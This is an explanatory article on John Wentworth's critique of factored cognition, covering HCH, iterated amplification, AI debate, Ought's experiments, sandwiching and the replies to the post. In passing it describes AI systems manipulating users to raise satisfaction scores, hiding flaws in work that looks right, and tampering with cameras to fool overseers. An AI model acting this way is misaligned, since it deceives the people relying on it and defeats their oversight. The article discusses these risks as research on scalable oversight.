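# Wentworth's "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" and the dispute over factored cognition

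## What factored cognition is and why its proponents expect it to work

Factored cognition, or problem factorization, means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small subtasks and giving each one to a worker who sees little or nothing of the rest. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, depend on it. On 5 August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the idea in a post on the forum LessWrong titled "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment". He thinks people are bad at splitting problems this way and expects proposals that depend on it to fail. The post is deliberately one-sided, and Wentworth presents it as a statement of his intuitions, not a considered judgement. The proposals predate the post and address a real difficulty in training AI systems.

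A machine learning system needs a training signal that marks its attempts as better or worse. In a board game, the rules provide one, and in photo labelling, a person can give the right answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks well, or even tell a good attempt from a bad one. The economy's performance would eventually show how well a policy worked, but only after years. Developers therefore tend to train on something easy to measure, which can go badly. If training rewards high satisfaction scores, for example, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano gave the example of asking an AI to write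 an infrastructure bill, where it is very hard for anyone to say which of two drafts is better.

People can easily record many ten-minute samples of their reasoning, but not many ten-year samples. The schemes below all try to use the short samples to do long tasks.

### HCH

The idealised version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Paul Christiano first described in a January 2016 post, *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018). A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems.

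As it stands the definition is circular. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work, and Christiano agreed with a commenter that in such cases HCH has no unique answer. Counting levels removes the circle:

- At level 0, a person answers a question alone, in a short time, perhaps an hour.
- At level 1, the same person has the same hour but can put subquestions to level 0 and get the answers at once.
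- At level n, the same person can put subquestions to level n−1.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work through the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person at level 2, who may ask two subquestions, asks which design costs less and which will be more useful to riders. The level-1 worker who gets the cost question asks what the designs would cost to build and what they would cost to maintain. A level-0 worker looks up what comparable projects cost and estimates the construction cost. The level-1 worker adds the construction and maintenance figures, and the person at the top weighs cost against usefulness and picks a design. Seven people have worked on the question (1 + 2 + 4), and the one who estimated the construction cost need not know that usefulness to riders was considered. Weighing cost against usefulness involves a value judgement. No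 outside standard sets how much money a shorter wait is worth, so the values have to come from the person who combines the answers.

If each worker asks two subquestions, each added level doubles the number of workers and adds one, so a tree with levels 0 to n has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 workers. A tree with 100 levels, numbered 0 to 99, therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nobody proposes building such a tree with real workers. HCH, which Wentworth nicknames "The Infinite Bureaucracy", is a target for training to approximate.

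In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what a smaller tree could do, with ten levels and with one day of thought and ten queries for each person. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could pass each other pointers (references to long documents, which save copying them out), but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Much of the later dispute is about whether this objection defeats factored cognition.

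### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification as a way of getting the tree's answers without the tree. It alternates between two steps.

The first step is amplification, in which a person answers a question with the current model's help. The person writes a subquestion, reads the model's answer, and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of rounds, the person answers the original question. The second step, which other writers call distillation, is to train the model to predict the answers that the person reaches with its help. The improved model then becomes the person's assistant, and the cycle repeats. To reduce the person's workload, the developers also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, and let it generate most of the training data.

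At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from the questions that the person answers unaided, which makes it an imitation of level 0. Once it can answer those, the person can break slightly harder questions into them, and a model that learns to imitate the result is an imitation of level 1. After n rounds the model should behave like level n. No one ever runs the exponentially large tree, because each round needs only one person (or the stand-in) and a few calls to the model.

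Evan Hubinger points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that the process reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor, with unlimited data, model size and training time. Christiano wrote in the HCH post that he did not know whether the trainable versions would be as capable as the learning algorithms inside them. His intuition was that a version using reinforcement learning (training by reward) probably could be, but that one using prediction alone probably could not.

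### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the same shortage of competent judges. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, rather than covering every consideration, until neither expects to change the judge's mind again. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others.

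Debate also depends on splitting problems up, as their prime-counting example shows. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half. If the overall total is false, the implied count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, Bob again picks the part with the error, and after 40 rounds they are disagreeing about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

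The full argument in a debate is a tree like the one in HCH, and the debaters follow one branch of it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, explained in another episode of AXRP (2021) that if the debaters look for a flaw and there is none where they end up, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise compares how a debate narrows to one easily checked claim with the manageable subtasks of factored cognition.

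Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about debates in which the judge is an algorithm H that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. If H only checks a finished answer, it can handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. In a debate, Alice can win if she has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until H decides for her. In symbols, this is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, debate extends H's reach to PSPACE, every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since nobody expects real systems to play perfectly. The theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via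 Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) tightens the result with protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its own running time is limited.

Debate requires less of people than HCH does. In debate, the AI systems find a way to split the problem, which a person has to do in HCH, and the judge usually reads the entire exchange. Ought (2020) later tried a stricter arrangement in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. But debate still requires that such a split exist and that the judge can assess the disputed step without having mastered the whole subject.

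### The factored cognition hypothesis

Studying whether thinking can be divided in this way doesn't require advanced AI. Ought, a research non-profit with Christiano on its board, took up the question. In a progress report, Ought (2018) said its mission was to work out how machine learning can support tasks that require thinking and reflection. It described splitting that work into "small, mostly context-free pieces" under the supervision of people who don't know the big picture.

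Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the project, describes a thought experiment. There are some questions you can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could clearly do more if, during those 15 minutes, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that you get their answers immediately. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. The question is what you still couldn't do.

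Goldhaber and Evans (2020) give the most exact wording in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a write-up of one of Ought's experiments. They ask whether complex cognitive tasks can be solved by recursive decomposition into "self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks", each easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the wider context. If the task is a hard physics problem, the person doing a subtask has not seen the problem and need not know that it concerns physics. This condition is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which everyone designing part of an electric car knows that they are making a car.

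A commenter under that post distinguished two questions: whether the assembled system stays aligned, given that each small part is aligned, and whether it is capable enough to compete with systems trained in other ways. The factored cognition hypothesis concerns the second question. If the hypothesis is false, even a perfectly safe HCH would be of little use, because developers would have strong reasons to build something else.

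On alignment, Hubinger argues that HCH consists entirely of people and the designers control what those people do, so the designers should be able to ensure that all the steering comes from the people rather than from memetic selection, the tendency of persuasive messages to be passed on more than others whether or not they are correct. cousin_it had raised an extreme form of this worry with Christiano, that HCH might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano accepted that somebody would have to rule out bad solutions of that kind.

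### The reasons for optimism about capability

The proponents' best argument is that iterated amplification needs only a small improvement in each round. Christiano and colleagues say that a person working with several copies of the model only has to do better than one copy. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, that is inefficient, but it still gives the model something better than itself to imitate, and the next round starts with the improved model.

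They also think copies of a model are easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite all these problems.

Proponents concede that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But they reply that the pieces are needed only to produce training data, and that the finished model can answer in one go, using whatever shortcuts it has learned.

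Christiano added in a 2021 interview that when an AI derives new facts from old ones in a long chain, a person who couldn't judge the last step in isolation would find it much easier after seeing the facts established by the earlier steps. Ought also favored factored cognition because recording people's explicit actions in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data. Its 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer contrasted systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems that get feedback only on final results.

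Christiano and colleagues first tested the training method in their 2018 amplification paper, using five toy tasks that included finding the shortest path between two points in a network and evaluating a variable after a string of assignments. In another task, the model is given a reshuffling σ of up to 64 items and must predict where item x ends up after k repetitions. The question can be split because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). To find where x is after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, then ask where an item in that position goes after 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

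The researchers generated those demonstrations with a separate hand-written program for each task. The training loop therefore worked on tasks that the researchers already knew how to split well. According to the paper, the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

Two years later, Hubinger stated the missing condition, which is that a person can always break a task they can't solve into easier subtasks. If that holds, amplification by imitation should be competitive. The condition only has to hold for people with the same training as those whose work the developers would collect. Hubinger added that it could fail if hard problems need "intuitive flashes of insight" that trees of people can't reproduce.

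## Wentworth's argument from companies, juries and outsourced work

Wentworth called the post the second in what would probably become a series of "uncharitable rants about alignment proposals". He published it so that people could argue directly with the intuitions behind his views, and he apologised in advance to everyone he would insult. He said his considered opinions are usually kinder.

One commenter objected that a deliberately one-sided post is probably wrong in places and leaves others to fix the errors and put together a coherent position. Wentworth agreed with the criticism but thought the format was worth it in this case, because it lets readers discuss where his beliefs come from, and because writing down raw intuitions takes so much less time than working out a considered view that he actually does it.

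The post consists largely of comparisons and jokes, and many of the reasons are in older posts that it links to or in Wentworth's replies to comments. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. HCH has the structure of a bureaucracy, in which workers with little time pass pieces of a problem down to subordinates. Debate has the structure of a jury trial, in which people who know less than the advocates pick a winner.
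2. Bureaucracies and juries reason badly, even when their members mean well.
3. A large part of the reason is that coordination is scarce, and so are interfaces, meaning whatever translates between the way one person or system represents a task and the way another does.
4. The workers in these schemes are people, or AI systems that imitate people, so the same shortages will hold them back.
5. Aligning an AI involves a great many subproblems, and people would have to be able to split nearly all of them.
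6. Schemes that depend on such splitting will therefore fail.

Wentworth's argument needs the fifth premise, which he supplied in the comments. He grants that some problems split well, since production lines and competitive markets exist. In one reply he requires only that people be able to split the large majority of real-world thinking problems. In others he sets a much harsher standard, saying that a single subproblem people can't split is enough to ruin the whole attempt. If each of a project's 500 subproblems independently has a 99% chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But this assumes that nobody notices a bad split and tries another.

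On the second premise, Wentworth imagines a proponent saying that everyone in HCH, unlike in a real bureaucracy, is just trying to help. He answers that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help. Office politics does a lot of damage, but he thinks the selection pressures behind it operate regardless of people's intentions, and he expects memetic selection to do similar damage in HCH.

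Wentworth's case against debate is much less developed. The imaginary proponent explains that the lawyers are superintelligent, that their arguments are too long for anyone to check, and that each lawyer points the jury to the holes in the other's argument. Wentworth replies only "I rest my case." This doesn't address how the question narrows in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example. A sceptic could say that few important questions narrow so neatly, but Wentworth doesn't make that argument in the post. The third and fourth premises also fit debate less well than HCH, because debate doesn't rely on people to work out how to split the problem.

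### Scarce coordination and scarce interfaces

The two causes come from a pair of posts that Wentworth wrote in 2020. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars. The salespeople don't know which ones, so they are confused when a customer calls about one. The two departments don't sit together or talk much, and even if marketing shared its list, somebody would have to put it into a form the salespeople could use. Wentworth thinks such failures matter more than they used to, because cheap travel and communication have hugely increased the number of people one could work with, while human brains have stayed much the same.

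*Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* deals with the translation step. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to leave a web page as it was but "put this part at the top". The engineer did so, and everything else moved down. The designer said nothing else needed to move, the engineer said it had to, and they argued for about 30 minutes. It turned out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so adding something at the top moved nothing in one program and everything in the other. These two at least knew they were failing to communicate. Wentworth worries more about cases where both sides wrongly believe they have understood each other.

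In HCH, every subquestion is a message of this kind. The person who reads it has only the words, without the writer's picture of the whole problem, and the writer in turn gets only the words of the answer. Neither of Wentworth's examples matches HCH exactly, though. The dealership's departments rarely talked, whereas HCH delivers every question and answer automatically. The designer and the engineer had different training and tools, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person.

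Wentworth's evidence that these skills are scarce is mostly about pay. He lists four occupations that mainly involve coordinating other people: entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers. All four tend to pay very well, and within each, people who solve more complicated coordination problems tend to earn more. Most of the highly valued technology start-ups he can think of also make their money from coordination, for example by matching buyers with sellers or drivers with passengers. For interfaces, he lists tax accountants, contract lawyers, lobbyists and programmers, who all translate what a client wants into the terms of a complicated system and charge a lot for it.

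This is decent evidence that something about these jobs is scarce, but it doesn't show that the scarce thing is coordination. Wentworth gives no wage data, and he picked the occupations because they came to mind. School secretaries and ambulance dispatchers also coordinate people all day, and they earn far less than bankers. A commenter on the coordination post suggested that the high pay may have other causes, such as the work being unpleasant or risky, or requiring scarce things like money, land, credentials, personal contacts or legal privileges. The start-ups are also evidence against a permanent shortage, since they got rich by making some kinds of coordination easier.

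A commenter on the 2022 post suggested that if good coordinators are so expensive, a scheme that can copy one for almost nothing should do better than any company. Wentworth replied that if adding coordinators kept helping, he would expect institutions to spend the largest share of their budgets on them, but most don't. He still gave the suggestion some weight and noted, against his own point, that managers may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

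Most of the remedies Wentworth describes give one person knowledge of both sides. A company brings in a project manager who understands both designers and engineers. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which made officers work alongside other branches of the military before they could rise to senior rank. Commanders opposed the law beforehand and, according to Wentworth, praised it after the first Iraq war. If organisations usually solve the problem this way, that counts against factored cognition, because a worker who has an hour and sees only one subquestion can't acquire that knowledge.

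Wentworth asked readers to test his view against their own working lives, and one commenter's detailed account supports it. The commenter had been on many engineering teams of about ten people, and agreed that such a team can design a better product than any member could alone. But the members had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task largely overlapped. A problem with a laser might be easiest to fix by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by realising that the customer needed something slightly different. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time. This is only one person's experience, but factored cognition likewise replaces a few people who have a lot of context with many who have very little.

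Wentworth also guesses that belief in factored cognition comes from inexperience. He thinks people straight out of university find it plausible, while anyone who has done thinking work at a company with more than a dozen employees finds it absurd. He has no survey to back this up, but he cites Ought's relay experiment, which he thinks went just as anyone who had watched real companies would expect.

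### The business owner and the lawyer

The most specific prediction in the post concerns sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She reasoned that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had probably absorbed enough medical knowledge to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but imitated the strangers by default. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about a subject than a model could get its best work out of it, and how they could tell they had.

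To study this, researchers pick a task on which the model falls between two groups of people, one less capable than it and one more capable. They try to help the less capable group reach the judgements that the more capable group would have reached. Cotra gave three examples:

- People who can't program try to train a model to write short functions as well as it does after training by software engineers.
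- People who know little about economics or physics try to match what experts in the field achieve in training a model to answer long questions about it.
- People who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match bilingual speakers in training a model to translate.

Wentworth loves this as an experiment and sees it as a test of factorization, because one party has the expert knowledge and the other has a use for it. But he rejects the idea that nobody knows how such experiments will turn out, because he thinks businesses run them all the time. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but has to rely on a lawyer who knows the law and not what the owner wants. In the analogy, the owner is the non-expert, the lawyer is the model, and the expert to match is an owner who also knows contract law. Wentworth expects an owner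 with that knowledge to write a much better contract in most cases than the other two together. He sees no good general solution to this problem, even though people have had it for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it.

He adds two cases he has seen first-hand. A product designer who can also program does far better than a designer working with an engineer, and a customer who understands mortgages probably gets a better deal than one who relies on a well-meaning salesman.

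The analogy is good, but it establishes less than Wentworth claims. He reports no comparison of actual contracts, so the size of the gap is unknown, and an owner with a lawyer presumably still does much better than one without. The argument from incentives shows only that nobody has found a general fix worth its price when the expert bills by the hour. An owner who could question a lawyer for a year at no charge might end up with a different contract.

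Wentworth had first used the example in 2021, in a discussion with Cotra about her proposal. Cotra said that the problem could be anywhere from "pretty easy" to "very hard", and that people hadn't put much effort into it yet. Wentworth gave an 80% probability that solving it in a way that works across subjects would require major conceptual progress on outer alignment (the problem of giving a system the right training objective). He also called sandwiching the most promising part of Cotra's proposal and expected experiments on it to be useful even if they failed. This assessment is much milder than the 2022 post, and probably closer to his considered view. They agreed that experts and their data must stay out of the training process entirely, because otherwise the non-experts wouldn't really have done the job.

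A commenter on the 2022 post objected that sandwiching is a way of assessing techniques, not a factorization experiment. Researchers hold back the correct answers in some field, let people with limited resources use any method they like to get good results, and then score the results against the answers. Cotra's text supports this reading. Splitting the problem among many people, as in HCH, is one of four methods she expects to help. The others are training models to assist people's judgement (by explaining technical terms, for example), getting models to explain their behaviour in simpler language, and training the workers and filtering out their mistakes.

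The commenter is right about the classification, so a failed sandwiching experiment would count against whichever methods the researchers had tried, and a success might have nothing to do with factored cognition. The objection doesn't refute the lawyer example, however, because the gap between someone who knows what they want and someone who knows how to get it exists whichever method people use to bridge it.

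### Outsourcing alignment research to AI

By 2023 Wentworth was making the argument without referring to trees of workers. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) addresses the hope that AI systems could do the research needed to align their successors. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining why nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

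Wentworth claims that the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. With luck, a well-meaning expert ignores the incoherent parts of the request and does something sensible. But the expert may deliver work that looks right and conceal the problems, or guess wrongly what the client wanted. Most plans for automating alignment research try to improve the expert, for instance by training the model further or having several copies talk to each other. Wentworth thinks these plans do almost nothing about the ignorance of the client, in this case the human researchers.

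His example of such a failure involves a GPT-3-style model, which continues whatever text it receives. A user asks the model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, even though it was never a prediction about the plan. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects mistakes in practice to be subtler.

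Choosing the expert is also a problem, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. With AI, the choice happens during training. If people try to reward a model for good alignment research but can't tell good research from bad, they may reward bad research.

Wentworth says that the usual engineering approach of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it can't work when the client doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong. He calls the problem "inherently unsolvable by iteration", which is stronger than his argument supports, since a few lines earlier he says only that failing and not noticing tend to go together. Clients who notice some of their failures can learn from those, though the ones they miss may be the most dangerous.

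Wentworth thinks better interfaces would help a little. He retells a story about an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side, so that pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But whoever added it knew what mistake the pilots were making, and someone designing an interface for alignment research would need similar knowledge. Some ideas also require understanding a long chain of other ideas first, and no interface can remove that requirement. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to learn as much about it as they can, especially the parts that concern systems much smarter than humans. He expects even partial understanding to help. A reviewer of the post objected that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so a client could benefit from an expert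 without being one.

The writer Gwern's essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, from the time of Claude 3.5, reaches a related conclusion. Gwern suggests that anyone who can't find a use for a language model should ask whether they could give the task to a human working for free. Often they couldn't, because explaining the context would take longer than doing the work. When Gwern wrote a short piece on why cats bite people who are stroking them, feedback from several models contributed less than 5% of its value. Gwern knew the subject well, so the obstacle can't have been the client's ignorance. The models lacked access to years of notes and to the site where the piece had to fit, and Gwern thought that existing models could probably have written it if someone had rebuilt the whole workflow around them. This supports Wentworth's view that interfaces are scarce, but suggests that some of the shortage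 can be fixed. It is less encouraging for his advice, since an expert client also had trouble outsourcing.

### Wentworth's account of the field

Wentworth ends the 2022 post by explaining why he wrote it. By his account, many new alignment researchers had come straight from university over the previous year, with little experience of working in companies. A plurality of them had taken the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. When he last looked, the course had a section on problem factorization but, as far as he knew, didn't mention Ought's experiment. It did include two papers that got decent results by choosing tasks that were easy to split and writing the splits in by hand, a description that fits the 2018 amplification paper. He expected the number of people working on what he considers a dead end to grow, but he gives no figures for this or for his claims about new researchers.

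Wentworth also recounts that in the summer of 2019, Christiano told him about HCH and a forthcoming experiment by Ought. Wentworth asked what the fallback plan was for when the experiment inevitably failed, and Christiano more or less answered that he would go back to more foundational research. Three years later Christiano had done so, which Wentworth credits mostly to experimental feedback. Ought ran the relay experiment in 2018, so Wentworth may have meant a later experiment or misremembered the year.

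Christiano had indeed moved to more foundational work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the AI may have information about the tampering that its human users lack.

But he gave different reasons for the move. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to do conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to it, and would probably have gone sooner if he hadn't ended up managing the alignment team. In another discussion he denied that he was going back to theory because he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready. He had already doubted them for years. Until mid-2017 he thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes,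 but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions.

Someone later asked on the forum, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?* Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train systems that surpass people, but that it had limits. A trained model stands in for a tree of subquestions that can be far larger than its human overseer could handle, but the model's own abilities now seemed to limit the tree's size. He called his next proposal, imitative generalization, "pretty contiguous" with amplification and said it rests on very similar assumptions. In the 2021 thread, Christiano also said he helped fund Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, which he thought would grow into a good test of applying machine learning to tasks where the goal is to outperform people.

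## The replies, and the points that divide the two sides

Commenters under the 2022 post mostly disagreed with Wentworth about how much of a hard project has to split cleanly and whether copies of one agent would fail the way companies do. Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about whether checking work is easier than producing it. They argued about this separately, but it affects the other two disputes.

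### How much has to split

One commenter thought that companies are a counterexample to Wentworth's view. The commenter said that groups clearly achieve things individuals can't, often by having different people work on different parts of the same thing. The commenter added that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when its investors cash out rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and basically all those worth over $100 million have more than 100 employees.

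Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring more than the reverse. As he remembered it, Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also did not deny that 100 people get more done in a month than one person does. They put in 100 times the hours, and at worst one can do the whole job while the others do nothing. Factored cognition requires more, because the group has to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work.

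Neither Wentworth nor the commenter had a data set. The commenter later wondered whether big companies work on splittable problems by definition, since otherwise they'd have no reason to hire. If so, big companies show that splittable problems exist, which Wentworth grants, but they don't show how common unsplittable problems are.

Wentworth's harsher standard allows no unsplittable subproblem at all. If each step again has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the outcome depends heavily on the number of steps, and modest precautions change it a great deal. The figures are only an illustration, as nobody has measured how often people split problems well:

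| Precaution | All 100 steps succeed | All 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| A check catches 90% of bad splits, and workers redo those | 90% | 36% |
| Three independent attempts at each step, and the majority wins | 97% | 74% |

However, both precautions are meant for bad splits that happen by accident. If people can't split a subproblem, a second and third attempt will fail too, especially when the workers are copies of one person. The check also helps only if somebody can recognise a bad split. An ordinary company can give one person a year to work on a subproblem that is hard to split, but HCH gives every worker the same short time.

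Another commenter thought people could trade examples for and against factorization forever without learning much. Wentworth answered that the existing world provides far more evidence than any experiment, with far less effort. He added that an endless stream of problems that people are bad at splitting would rule the approach out, because it requires that the large majority of problems can be split. But a long list of failures doesn't show that failures are common, and neither side estimated how common they are. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about mathematics than about anything touching the real world.

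### Whether copies of one agent would fail as companies do

Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, thought Wentworth relied too heavily on intuitions about human institutions. Dai pointed out that real people have different interests and values, even if most of them mean to help, and that HCH can add coordinators with almost no extra resources.

Dai's confidence in the first point came from economics. Economists use models in which people want different things to explain why large firms exist and why monopolies do damage. Dai argued that if everyone in the models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency would disappear, and it would be puzzling that people work in hierarchies instead of selling their services to each other as contractors.

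Wentworth had read some of the same literature but drew a different conclusion. He thinks a major limit is credit assignment, working out whose contribution led to a good or bad result. That takes information as well as good motives. For example, a producer learns from a price how much other people need a material, and would have to know this even if everyone shared a single goal.

A third commenter supported Wentworth's side with a story from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates often spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then switched to a tax of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and let everyone do as they wished. The negotiations mostly stopped. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, so the price must have helped by letting them see how much their choices affected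 the others. The story also supports Wentworth's opponents, though, because a group with shared aims solved most of its coordination problem with a simple rule.

Dai accepted that prices carry information but said that conflicting interests make things worse, because people misstate their prices and some worthwhile trades never happen. Dai also argued that slow, laborious fact-finding isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, since the tree has unlimited free labour. Dai was "pretty skeptical about HCH" for other reasons, and mainly wanted to know why shared values and free labour together wouldn't be enough.

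Wentworth replied that most of the start-ups he had worked at had about 20 people, who seemed basically aligned and weren't trying to grab credit, yet the companies still had plenty of coordination problems. This is a decent reply on values, but it is weaker on labour, because a start-up can't bring in a thousand free coordinators. The engineer who had worked on many ten-person teams gave a reason why extra labour might not help, which is that "all abstractions are leaky". A worker gets a simplified description of the task, and the details it leaves out turn out to matter. A thousand coordinators who each know a small part of the project would have the same trouble.

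Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, agreed with Dai and added four reasons why real bureaucracies are a poor guide to factored cognition. Wentworth had blamed optimism about the approach on inexperience, but Shah had correctly predicted, before anyone ran the relay experiment, that it would go badly.

The first point was that typical bureaucrats aren't aligned with the bureaucracy's purpose. Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any different. Shah said he was picturing an AI that does the task about as well as a person but lacks the person's other wants. He conceded that getting such an AI may be the hard part, though he considered that a separate problem. He also thought that identical workers would have less politics among them, even if they had human wants.

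Shah also pointed out that designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee in it. Wentworth accepted this but replied that if the whole scheme depends on good protocols, they should be much more central to the proposals, and researchers should urgently test them on people. Ought was the only group he knew of doing anything like that.

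Shah and Wentworth disagreed more sharply about size. Shah thought that a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers might be able to use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He allowed that this might reverse at enormous sizes, but said one could defend anything that way. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if small and medium-sized groups of copies already do better than one copy. He expected that they would, partly because he thought small human teams seem to do better than individuals.

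Shah's last point was that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. Someone objected that safety measures, such as making an AI keep its reasoning transparent, might be just as burdensome. Shah was unsure, but expected developers to think harder about their rules than governments and the public do about the rules they impose on bureaucracies.

Shah then said he imagined a group of Shahs doing much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth imagined copies of himself and agreed that a small team of them would do far better than he does alone. Christiano only needs a few copies to beat one copy in each round, but Wentworth's agreement may not concede that, because he was probably not imagining colleagues who each have an hour and see one subquestion. He also expected a larger group of Wentworths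 to do fine, mainly because the group wouldn't use very many of its members.

#### Memetic selection

Wentworth gave Dai an example of how memetic selection could damage even a tree of well-meaning workers. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question, instead writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker up may pass it on. A large tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those best at getting passed on.

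A rough calculation shows that the danger comes from messages that get past workers more than half the time. Suppose each worker asks two subquestions and passes such a message up with probability q. There are 2ᵈ workers d levels down, and a message from any one of them reaches the top with probability qᵈ. If a fraction r of those workers start such messages, the expected number that reach the top is r(2q)ᵈ, ignoring competition between messages. With r at one in a million and d at 30, the expected number is about one billionth if q is 0.4 and about 46 if q is 0.9.

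Because the workers are identical copies, a message that persuades one will probably persuade them all, so q could be close to 1. But the designers could also give every copy the same rule, such as discarding any answer that doesn't address the question. That rule would stop Wentworth's example, but not a bad argument that looks like a proper answer.

One of Wentworth's critics replied that a cautious HCH tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams attacking each other's work, as in science. On this view, memetic selection makes HCH inefficient, which doesn't matter in a thought experiment, but doesn't make it incapable. Another commenter similarly suggested designing incentives and monitoring the workers. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all that work itself, and that the work seems about as hard as alignment.

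Wentworth was less certain when someone asked him about a tree made of carefully chosen people who can run experiments. He joked that copies of himself would refuse to take part and return the answer "lol nope". He thought the copies would be fine in something more like a society, with small teams, forums and bounties, and would probably watch out for memetic selection. But he distrusted this conclusion, because most people probably think a bureaucracy of themselves would work well, and he thinks most of them are wrong.

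#### Programs, insects and immune systems

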